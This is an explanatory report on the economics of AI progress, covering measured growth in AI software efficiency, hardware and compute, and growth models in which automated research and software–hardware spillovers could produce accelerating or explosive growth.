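# Economics of AI progress: research spillovers between software and hardware in multi-sector growth models

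## How AI progress is measured and how economists model research

The economics of AI progress is the study of how fast artificial intelligence improves and what determines that speed. AI systems have improved because researchers have found better algorithms, chip makers have sold more computing power per dollar, and companies have spent more on chips every year. Economists study this process using ideas from growth theory, the branch of economics concerned with how technology and incomes rise over decades. Some of their models have several research sectors, and a discovery in one sector can help researchers in another, which economists call a research spillover. For example, better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better AI software can help engineers design chips.

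AI systems now do part of the research on AI, so progress could feed on itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models when this feedback would be strong enough to make growth speed up without limit. Such a model requires measured growth rates for each sector and an equation that links research effort to discoveries.

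### Software, hardware and spending

Software efficiency (S) is how much AI performance a given amount of computation yields. It rises when researchers improve algorithms, training techniques or data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the common name for this growth, algorithmic progress, in its collection *AI software progress*. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure software efficiency as the inverse of the training computation required to reach a given level of capability. If a model needed 100 units of computation last year and an equally capable one needs 50 today, software efficiency has doubled.

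Hardware quality (H) is how much computation a dollar of chips buys. Compute, the amount of computation available, is hardware quality times spending on chips. Effective compute is compute times software efficiency, which gives the amount of computation the old algorithms would need to do the same job.

effective compute = S × H × spending on chips

Gains in chip spending, hardware performance per dollar and software efficiency multiply. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and about $196 billion in 2025, adjusted for inflation, or 1.63 times as much. The average dollar also bought 91 percent more performance in 2025, so the chips sold that year supplied about 1.63 × 1.91 = 3.1 times as much compute as those sold the year before. If software efficiency tripled over the same year, which is close to several estimates, effective compute from new chips grew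 to about 9.3 times its 2024 level, a gain of roughly 830 percent. Adding the separate gains of 63, 91 and 200 percent would give only 354 percent.

The multiplication is a simplification because it assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in small and very large models. Cunningham and colleagues note that a fuller account would allow for gains that depend on scale. It would also cover what models can do in practice, beyond their scores on a single training measure.

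*Hardware and software* is about the economist Jakub Growiec's "hardware-software framework", which addresses a different subject from this report. The framework divides factors of production into hardware (physical labour, machines and compute) and software (human thought and digital programs).

### How fast each part grows

Davidson and colleagues start from Epoch AI figures for growth of 110 percent a year in software efficiency and 37 percent a year in hardware quality. These rates are continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every instant instead of once a year. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g multiplies by e^g each year, where e is about 2.718. At 110 percent, software efficiency multiplies by e^1.10, or about 3.0, each year, compared with 2.1 for an ordinary annual rate of 110 percent. At 37 percent, hardware quality multiplies by about 1.45 each year and doubles in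 about 1.9 years (0.693 / 0.37, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Economists like continuous rates because when quantities are multiplied together, their growth rates add. The growth rate of effective compute, for example, is the sum of the rates for software, hardware and spending.

A newer estimate for hardware comes from Epoch AI, which divided the total computing performance of the chips sold each quarter by the dollars buyers paid for them. It found that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is equivalent to a continuous rate of 40 percent and a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent and includes the older figure, which is 45 percent when expressed as an annual rate. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then rose to a pace close to doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell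 generation of chips. Prices also include the seller's profit margin, so part of any change in performance per dollar can come from the market rather than from engineering.

The world's total stock of AI computing capacity has grown faster than hardware quality because buyers also purchase more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The count in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers chips ready for installation, some of which are not yet running.

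Recent growth looks slower. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, against roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. It says the signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. The total stock comes mostly from recent sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth should slow towards that rate. This may already be happening. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

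Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in new compute by the 1.49-fold growth in hardware quality gives growth of about 1.7-fold a year in worldwide spending on chips. Compute spending is growing much faster at the leading AI companies, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used in training runs for frontier language models grows fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. The ratio is 1.4, roughly what one would expect if cheaper computation made up the difference.

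Software efficiency is the hardest of these to measure, because nobody sells it by the unit. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated it from the price of reaching a given score on benchmark tests. That price fell five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, but cheaper hardware and competition between sellers account for some of the fall. They therefore looked only at open models, which limits the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, leaving a gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports this result alongside an Epoch AI estimate that the computation needed for a set level of performance halves every eight months (2.8-fold a year) and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

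A longer series points to a somewhat lower rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year on average. This figure describes progress at one modest level of ability, and progress at the frontier may differ. Threefold a year is thus a reasonable central figure, though estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Gundlach reports the 1.6-fold rate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* for models of fixed size and data, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for recent models that catch up with the frontier.

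| Quantity | Yearly factor | Continuous rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, figure in Davidson and colleagues | 3.0 | 110% | 7.6 months |
| Software efficiency at GPT-2 level, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | 94% | 8.9 months |
| Hardware quality, figure in Davidson and colleagues | 1.45 | 37% | 1.9 years |
| Hardware quality, 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 40% | 1.7 years |
| World stock of AI compute, since 2022 | 3.3 | 119% | 7 months |
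| New compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 92% | 9 months |
| Compute in frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5 | 161% | 5.2 months |

If software efficiency grows at 110 percent and new compute at 92 percent, software accounts for a little over half of the growth in effective compute, though this share is no more reliable than the estimate of software growth.

### The ideas production function

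Growth rates record what has happened. To say what would happen with more researchers, or with AI systems doing the research, economists use an ideas production function. In words, it makes the pace of technological progress depend on how much effort goes into research and on how far the technology has already come. The version that Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones's growth model of 1995 is

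dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which could be software efficiency or hardware quality, and dA/dt is how much it improves per unit of time. L is research effort. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelization penalty. Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the pace of discovery, because some researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. With λ = 1, doubling research effort would double the pace of progress, but with λ = 0.5 it raises the pace by only 41 percent.

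The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns, or how much harder further progress gets as a technology advances. If β = 1, doubling the technology's level halves its growth rate for the same research effort, so each further 1 percent improvement takes twice the work. If β = 0.5, the same doubling lowers the growth rate by 29 percent. If β = 0, past progress does not slow later growth.

Suppose research effort grows steadily. More effort raises the growth rate of technology, while the advance of the technology lowers it. The two effects cancel when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. From then on technology grows at a constant rate, which economists call a balanced growth path. On a balanced growth path in a model with several sectors, every technology grows at a constant rate, though the rates can differ, as they do for software and hardware.

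Rearranging that condition gives the quantity that much of the empirical work tries to measure, the returns to research:

r = λ / β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

In a hypothetical industry where research effort grows by 20 percent a year and technology by 30 percent, r = 30 / 20 = 1.5. In the long run, each doubling of research effort therefore brings one and a half doublings of the technology.

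The calculation is popular because it needs only two growth rates, but it works only on a balanced growth path. If technology growth is still rising after a surge of hiring, the ratio is below the true r. The ratio also doesn't determine λ and β separately. An industry with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 has r = 1.5, and so does one with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2. They have the same long-run growth but adjust to a shock at different speeds. In the example, half of a small departure from the balanced path disappears in about 5 years when λ is 0.75 and in about 12 years when it is 0.3.

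The made-up industry can sustain its 30 percent growth only if its research effort keeps doubling every three and a half years. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It lasts only while research inputs keep growing, because ideas get harder to find. If the industry stopped adding researchers, its technology would keep improving, but its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero. There is good evidence for the assumption that ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to sustain steady growth.

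### Slowing, exponential and explosive growth

When no research inputs are added from outside, how technology grows depends on how strongly progress responds to the level of technology. Cunningham and colleagues express this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. In the equation above, with research effort fixed, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is 1 − β. The table shows three technologies with elasticities of 0, 1 and 2. Each starts at a level of 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. Growth rates are in brackets.

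| Year | Slowing (elasticity 0) | Exponential (elasticity 1) | Explosive (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (10%) | 1.0 (10%) | 1.0 (10%) |
| 5 | 1.5 (6.7%) | 1.6 (10%) | 2.0 (20%) |
| 8 | 1.8 (5.6%) | 2.2 (10%) | 5.0 (50%) |
| 9 | 1.9 (5.3%) | 2.5 (10%) | 10.0 (100%) |
| 10 | 2.0 (5.0%) | 2.7 (10%) | infinite |

The columns are similar for the first few years. Under slowing growth, the technology takes ten years to double and would take another twenty to double again. Under exponential growth, it doubles every 6.9 years. Under explosive growth, the first doubling takes five years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Because the intervals keep halving, their total approaches ten years, and the equation reaches infinity at year 10. Economists also call this hyperbolic growth, and some call the end point a singularity.

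An explosion in this sense, with technology becoming infinite in finite time, requires the growth rate to rise fast enough as technology advances. This happens whenever the elasticity stays at a fixed value above 1. If the growth rate instead rose by one percentage point every year, growth would accelerate forever, but technology would still be finite on every date.

With β above zero and a fixed number of human researchers, the elasticity is always below 1 and growth slows. It can exceed 1 only if better technology also brings more research effort, as it would if AI systems did the research and improved with each advance. No real technology reaches infinity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the elasticity can also fall along the way, for instance when researchers run short of data or of compute for experiments. Growth would then speed up for a while and slow again.

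## Models with one research sector

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument relies on each machine designing a successor that is a better designer than itself.

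Good's conclusion doesn't follow, because better designers may also face harder problems. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show this with a toy model. A fixed set of computers runs one AI system, which writes one research paper a month. After 2 months, its first two papers double the system's efficiency, so the same computers can run two copies. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the next needs 6 papers, which two copies write in 3 months, and the one after needs 18, which four copies write in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though every system designs a better successor, as Good required.

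If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the model reaches infinity after 8 months. Doublings get faster only if this factor is below two, because the number of AI researchers doubles each time.

### From Jones to automated research

In Jones's 1995 model, which has one technology and one pool of researchers, steady growth requires ever more researchers. Eth and Davidson note that the model can therefore explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Many rival growth models cannot easily explain this.

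The extra researchers came from a growing population, and Jones suggested that technology had made that growth possible. This feedback was once strong enough to accelerate growth. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has since slowed, which weakens the link from better technology to more researchers.

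Machines could restore the link. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out in 2017 when automation would make growth accelerate or explode, and Cunningham and colleagues treat their paper as the foundation of the economics of self-improving AI. In a one-sector version of the argument, capital (K), which includes computers, does research alongside a fixed number of people:

growth rate of A = K^b / A^β

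Here b is the percentage rise in the pace of research from 1 percent more capital. Better technology raises output, and firms invest part of the extra output in more capital. If a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by k percent, growth explodes when b × k is greater than β, which measures diminishing returns. In a standard model where capital earns a third of national income, k is 1.5. With b = 0.5, b × k is 0.75, so growth explodes if β = 0.7 but not if β = 0.8. Growth can therefore explode even when machines do only part of the research, provided enough of the extra output becomes research capital. In their review of the macroeconomics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

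### When software can accelerate on fixed compute

AI software can feed back into research without any new capital. If AI systems do all the software research, the research effort is AI labour, which is compute (C) times software efficiency (S). More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Putting C × S in place of L in the ideas production function gives

growth rate of S = (C × S)^λ / S^β = C^λ × S^(λ − β)

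With compute fixed, C^λ is constant, so the growth rate depends only on S^(λ − β). As software improves, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. Since r = λ / β, growth speeds up exactly when r is greater than 1.

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). The table shows the results for λ = 1, starting from software's recent continuous growth rate of 110 percent a year.

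| β | r | Change in growth rate per doubling of software | 1st doubling takes | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | × 1.15 | 7.1 months | 4.1 months | 2.0 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | × 1.00 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | × 0.87 | 8.1 months | 14.1 months | 28.2 months |

The first doublings take about as long in all three cases, so early data would hardly distinguish them. The tenth doubling takes 14 times as long with β = 1.2 as with β = 0.8. With β = 0.8, the level of software in the equation becomes infinite after about four and a half years.

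The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is still 1.25, but each doubling of software raises the growth rate by only 7 percent instead of 15 percent. Ord derives the same condition but uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on technology in the equation for dA/dt. This exponent also exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, but its value generally differs from λ / β.

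### How Eth and Davidson apply the condition

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research on it doubles. This matches λ / β when λ is 1. They count a gain in capability as a doubling if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. They justify a constant r by arguing that researchers find the easiest ideas first and that each idea improves software by some percentage. They also point to industries such as shipbuilding and aerospace, where costs have fallen by a similar proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis.

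Eth and Davidson estimate from past progress in AI and other software that r is roughly 1 to 4. Because those gains came while researchers' supply of compute was growing, and a software-only explosion would have to happen on fixed hardware, they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2. They give a software explosion a 30 to 60 percent chance if hardware stays constant and people don't intervene.

They also calculate how fast progress would be on either side of the threshold, r = 1. Suppose software doubles in one month when AI first takes over all the research. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. With r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress can therefore be very fast in the first year even when r is below 1, although it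 can't keep accelerating.

Later estimates of r remain close to the threshold. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, puts r for software at around 1 and the chance of acceleration from software alone at about 50 percent. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and finds an explosion in 49 percent of simulations. These estimates share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement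 between independent estimates would be.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In their model, progress accelerates without more people or compute only if a one-point gain raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that a one-point gain has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived, though they see signs that this effect is growing.

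### Research quality and research time

The software-only model treats AI researchers as interchangeable units of labour. Tadepalli objects that enough weak researchers could then replace any strong one. The model implies, for example, that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates efficiency, which increases the amount of AI labour, from capability, which determines the share of research tasks AI can do. In that model, an explosion occurs only if both improve fast enough.

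Ord argues that the standard equation models a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI labour grows but its quality stays fixed, so it offers little information about growing intelligence. Ord considers it something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also choose to make their successors smarter. This reasoning holds only if the equation is right about how much extra labour helps, which Tadepalli disputes.

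The equation also assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the next one, but a developer has to train a new system before it can do any research. Ord calls the time each loop takes the generation time, and shows that technology cannot reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, however large the gains from each. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different single-number threshold and similarly concludes that once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits further acceleration.

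Training runs might get shorter. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs can fit into 20 months. Developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, leaving less for improving their systems. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they leave the question open.

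The threshold also depends on the equation's form. Ord shows that if dA/dt equals A × log(A), rather than A raised to a fixed power above 1, growth accelerates forever without an explosion. It would be hard to distinguish the two equations using a few years of data, so evidence of acceleration would not by itself show that an explosion was coming.

### Pooling software and hardware

A one-sector model can cover both software and hardware by treating them as a single technology. The natural choice is their product, S × H, which is the AI performance a dollar of chips provides. With the growth rates that Davidson and colleagues use, this product grows at 110 + 37 = 147 percent a year.

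To find r, economists divide the combined growth rate of software and hardware, 147 percent a year (110 for software plus 37 for hardware), by the growth rate of research effort. But research effort grows at very different rates in the two sectors. If it grows 110 percent a year in software and 7.4 percent in hardware, dividing 147 by 110 gives an r of about 1.3, while dividing by 7.4 gives about 20. Both calculations credit one group of researchers with the other group's discoveries. If the sectors are measured separately, with no allowance for spillovers between them, r is 110 / 110 = 1 for software and 37 / 7.4 = 5 for hardware.

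Pooling the two groups of researchers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the groups start equal in size. Total research effort then grows at 59 percent a year, the average of the two rates, which gives an r of 2.5. A year later, software has almost three quarters of the researchers, total effort is growing at 83 percent, and r has fallen to 1.8. After another year, r is 1.5. An economist looking at the pooled data would conclude that ideas were rapidly getting harder to find, although returns had not changed in either sector.

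The pooled model also predicts the same gain whether new researchers work on software or hardware. With r = 1.3, doubling research effort eventually raises S × H about 2.5-fold. With separate returns of 1 for software and 5 for hardware, doubling only the software researchers raises it twofold, doubling only the hardware researchers raises it 32-fold, and doubling both raises it 64-fold. These figures are illustrative, since returns probably wouldn't stay constant over such large gains, but they show why no single r can describe both sectors.

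Pooling software and hardware research into one sector matters most when AI takes over research in one before the other. If AI systems did all the software research and none of the hardware research, a pooled model with r above 1 would predict an explosion in both. Because the model has only one technology, it cannot represent software speeding up while chip design continues at a human pace, or spillovers such as better chips helping software researchers.

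The one-sector model is still useful for studying software alone over a period of months, because chip supply changes slowly enough that fixed compute is a reasonable approximation. The model has only two important parameters, λ and β, and its main prediction depends on whether their ratio exceeds 1. Economists can estimate that ratio from past data, before AI has automated any research, and can identify which measurements would help most in determining whether it exceeds 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, the most important measurement is the growth rate of software efficiency. An explosion occurs in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

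## Two research sectors that speed each other up

A model that treats software and hardware as separate sectors needs an ideas production function for each. Davidson and colleagues build such a model for any number of sectors and call it an innovation network, because research in one sector can make research in another more productive. In their full model, AI also does some of the research, and higher output funds more of it. The simpler version below has only human researchers, so the sectors affect each other only when progress in one technology helps people improve the other.

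### Two linked equations

Each sector starts with the equation for a single technology, in which research effort raises the growth rate and past progress lowers it. The two-sector model adds one term to each equation:

growth rate of S = L_S^λ × H^φ_S / S^β_S

growth rate of H = L_H^λ × S^φ_H / H^β_H

L_S and L_H are the numbers of software and hardware researchers. Each sector has its own diminishing returns, β_S and β_H, but both share the same λ to keep the notation short. The new terms are the direct spillovers. A 1 percent rise in hardware quality speeds up software progress by φ_S percent, given the same researchers and starting algorithms. With φ_S = 0.2, doubling hardware quality makes software progress 15 percent faster. Similarly, a 1 percent rise in software efficiency speeds up hardware progress by φ_H percent.

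A spillover from hardware to software exists only if better chips make the next algorithm easier to find. This is separate from the multiplication in effective compute, through which better chips and better algorithms multiply each other's value to a user even when both spillovers are zero.

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) presented an earlier version of the model without direct spillovers. In that version, software and hardware speed each other up only by making AI workers more plentiful or by raising the output that pays for chips. If people did all the work, progress in chips would not affect the pace of software research. With direct spillovers, the two sectors can interact before any automation.

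### Solving for steady growth

On a balanced growth path, the forces that raise software's growth rate exactly offset the one that lowers it. Let n_S be the growth rate of software researchers and g_S and g_H the growth rates of the two technologies. More researchers push software's growth rate up by λ × n_S percent a year, and better hardware pushes it up by φ_S × g_H percent. Software's own advance pulls it down by β_S × g_S percent. The growth rate is therefore constant when

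β_S × g_S = λ × n_S + φ_S × g_H

Dividing by β_S, and doing the same for hardware, gives

g_S = r_S × n_S + (φ_S / β_S) × g_H

g_H = r_H × n_H + (φ_H / β_H) × g_S

The first term in each equation is the one-sector result, which is the returns to research multiplied by the growth in the number of the sector's own researchers. The second term is the sector's gain from the other technology.

Suppose that λ is 1, β is 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, and the number of researchers grows 10 percent a year in each sector. Returns to research are then 1 and 5. Without spillovers, software grows 10 percent a year and hardware 50 percent. Now add a spillover of 0.2 into software and 0.1 into hardware. These two values are illustrative and don't come from data. The equations become

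g_S = 10 + 0.2 × g_H

g_H = 50 + 0.5 × g_S

Substituting the second equation into the first gives g_S = 20 + 0.1 × g_S, so software grows 20 / 0.9 = 22.2 percent a year. Hardware grows 50 + 0.5 × 22.2 = 61.1 percent. Software now doubles every 3.1 years instead of every 6.9, even though the software sector has no more researchers than before.

Adding up the rounds of feedback gives the same answer. Hardware's 50 percent growth adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 percentage points to software's growth, and software's 10 percent growth adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 percentage points to hardware's. Each addition then spills over to the other sector in the next round.

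| Source of growth | Software (points) | Hardware (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Own researchers | 10 | 50 |
| Round 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Round 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Round 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All later rounds | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 22.2 | 61.1 |

Most of software's gain arrives in round 1 and doesn't depend on the feedback loop through hardware. If better software did nothing for chip research, hardware would still grow 50 percent a year and software would grow 20 percent. The loop adds only 2.2 percentage points to software's growth.

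### When the loop explodes

Solving the two equations for any parameter values gives, for software,

g_S = (r_S × n_S + (φ_S / β_S) × r_H × n_H) / (1 − loop strength)

loop strength = (φ_S × φ_H) / (β_S × β_H)

The loop strength is the fraction of an improvement that comes back after a trip through both sectors. It is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 in the example, which is why each entry in the table is a tenth of the one two rows above it in the same column. If the loop strength is above 1, each trip returns more than it started with. The rounds then have no finite total and no balanced growth path exists. Growth explodes when

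φ_S × φ_H > β_S × β_H

Growth can explode in two sectors together even if it would not in either alone. With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, a fixed number of researchers and no spillovers, growth in both sectors would fade towards zero. But spillovers of 0.5 in each direction are enough for an explosion, because their product (0.25) exceeds the product of the two βs (0.2).

A phase diagram shows why. It plots hardware's growth rate on the horizontal axis and software's on the vertical axis, and each balance equation is a straight line. In the example with 10 percent growth in researchers, software's line starts at 10 on the vertical axis and rises 0.2 points for every point to the right. Software growth speeds up below this line and slows down above it. Hardware's line starts at 50 on the horizontal axis and rises 2 points for every point to the right. Hardware growth speeds up to the left of this line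 and slows down to the right. The lines cross where hardware grows 61 percent and software 22 percent, and the economy moves towards that crossing from any starting point.

Stronger spillovers make software's line steeper and hardware's line flatter, so the crossing moves up and to the right until, at the threshold, the lines are parallel. With spillovers of 0.5 in each direction, software's line rises 0.5 points for every point to the right and hardware's rises only 0.4, so they never meet. Both growth rates rise in the widening region between the lines, and an economy that enters this region cannot leave it.

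The further the loop is above the threshold, the sooner growth explodes. Suppose spillovers are 0.5 in each direction, hardware starts out growing 50 percent a year and software 23 percent, and the number of researchers stays constant. Both growth rates double after 30 years, again after 15 more, and again after another 7.5. They become infinite after 60 years. If the number of researchers keeps growing 10 percent a year, this happens in a little under 20 years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues make the same point about their full model in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, where they note that near the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge even though the dynamics are explosive.

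At the threshold, a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. If the number of researchers is growing, both growth rates rise without limit, but technology stays finite at every date. Ord describes this kind of acceleration without an explosion, but in the two-sector model it occurs only when the two products are exactly equal.

### More than two sectors

AI progress could depend on more than two kinds of research. Chip-making equipment, for example, might be a sector of its own. With many sectors, each has a balance equation with one spillover term for every other sector:

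g_i = r_i × n_i + sum over the other sectors j of (φ_ij / β_i) × g_j

Here φ_ij is the spillover into sector i from sector j. The ratios φ_ij / β_i form a table called the feedback matrix, with a row for each sector that receives spillovers and a column for each sector that sends them. In the example it is

| | From software | From hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Into software | 0 | 0.2 |
| Into hardware | 0.5 | 0 |

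Multiplying a list of growth rates by this matrix gives the next round of spillovers. After many rounds, the mix of sectors settles into a fixed pattern, and each round is the last one multiplied by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Growth settles down if this eigenvalue is below 1, because the rounds shrink, and explodes if it is above 1. In a two-sector loop, the rounds alternate between sectors instead, so the eigenvalue is the average multiple per round. It equals the square root of the loop strength, because a trip around the loop takes two rounds, and is 0.32 in the example.

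Davidson and colleagues state the general result as the first proposition of their paper. When the largest eigenvalue is below 1, the balanced growth rates are

g = (I + F + F² + F³ + ...) × b = (I − F)⁻¹ × b

where F is the feedback matrix, b lists the growth each sector would have from its own researchers alone, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. F × b is the first round of spillovers, F² × b is the second, and so on. The matrix (I − F)⁻¹ is called the Leontief inverse, after the economist Wassily Leontief, who used it for industries that buy from one another. Making more steel takes coal, mining that coal takes more steel, and the inverse adds up the whole chain. Here it adds up research spillovers instead of purchases. In the example it is

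| | Per point of software's own growth | Per point of hardware's own growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| Hardware | 0.56 | 1.11 |

If each sector relied only on its own researchers, software would grow 10 percent and hardware 50 percent. Because each sector also speeds up the other, software grows 1.11 × 10 + 0.22 × 50 ≈ 22.2 percent.

The eigenvalue test is needed because checking sectors in pairs can give the wrong answer. Suppose three sectors each have β = 1 and a spillover of 0.6 from each of the others. Any two of them on their own have a loop strength of 0.36 and would settle into steady growth. With all three, each sector receives 0.6 from two sources, so the largest eigenvalue is 1.2 and growth explodes. One-way spillovers alone can never cause an explosion. If hardware helps software but software doesn't help hardware, the eigenvalue is zero, however large the spillover.

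Cunningham and colleagues use a slightly different matrix. Its entries are the percentage changes in dS/dt and dH/dt when each technology improves by 1 percent, so each sector's own diminishing returns appear on the diagonal as 1 − β. In the example, the diagonal entries are 0 and 0.8, and the off-diagonal entries are the spillovers, 0.2 and 0.1. The largest eigenvalue is 0.82 instead of 0.32. It crosses 1 at the same spillovers in both versions, so both give the same result on whether growth explodes, but values above or below 1 aren't comparable between them.

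The test also works for things that accumulate but are not technologies, such as capital. The 2025 version of the model by Davidson and colleagues applies it to an economy with one technology, ordinary capital and no AI. Their best guess for β, the diminishing returns to research, is 3.4. Capital earns 0.4 of income, which gives it diminishing returns of 0.6. A 1 percent rise in technology speeds up investment by 1 percent, while a 1 percent rise in capital speeds up research by only 0.1 percent. The product of these two links is 0.1 and the product of the two diminishing returns is about 2, so the loop has only a twentieth of the strength needed for explosive growth. This is consistent with the absence of such growth in economies with plenty of machines and laboratories.

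*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* applies the same mathematics to individual AI developers, which learn from each other through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose each of two developers gets back 80 percent of an improvement through its own research and another 30 percent through the other developer's. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but the largest eigenvalue for the pair is 1.1. An estimate based on a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

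### What a second sector changes

In the one-sector model, software's long-run growth depends only on growth in the number of software researchers. In the two-sector example, growth in the number of hardware researchers accounts for 11.1 of software's 22.2 percentage points of annual growth. If software companies stopped adding researchers, software would still grow 11.1 percent a year in the long run because chips would keep improving. Growth would fade if neither sector added researchers.

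An economist who ignored spillovers would overestimate r for software, because they would credit software researchers with some growth that came from better chips. Dividing software's 22.2 percent growth by the 10 percent growth in its researchers gives an r of 2.2, but the true value is 1. In a one-sector model of automated research, an r of 2.2 implies that software would accelerate on fixed compute, while an r of 1 is the threshold for acceleration.

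Spillovers also affect where extra researchers do the most good. In the example, if the number of hardware researchers grew one percentage point faster, long-run growth would rise by 1.1 points in software and 5.6 points in hardware. The same increase for software researchers would also add 1.1 points in software, but only 0.6 in hardware. This comparison ignores cost, and raising the growth rate of researcher numbers by a point costs more in a sector that already employs more people. Earlier papers used multi-sector models to study this choice for the whole economy. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* finds that a planner who values long-term growth should put more research into the sectors at the centre of the innovation network.

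Hardware researchers have such a large effect because hardware has a low β. Anything that speeds up hardware progress, whether more researchers or better software, raises hardware's growth rate until diminishing returns offset the boost. With β = 0.2, growth rises five times as much before this happens as it would with β = 1. If hardware's β were also 1, the same spillovers would result in growth of 12.2 percent a year for software and 11.2 percent for hardware. In a larger network, the strength of every loop that passes through hardware is divided by hardware's β, so hardware's weak diminishing returns strengthen all of these loops.

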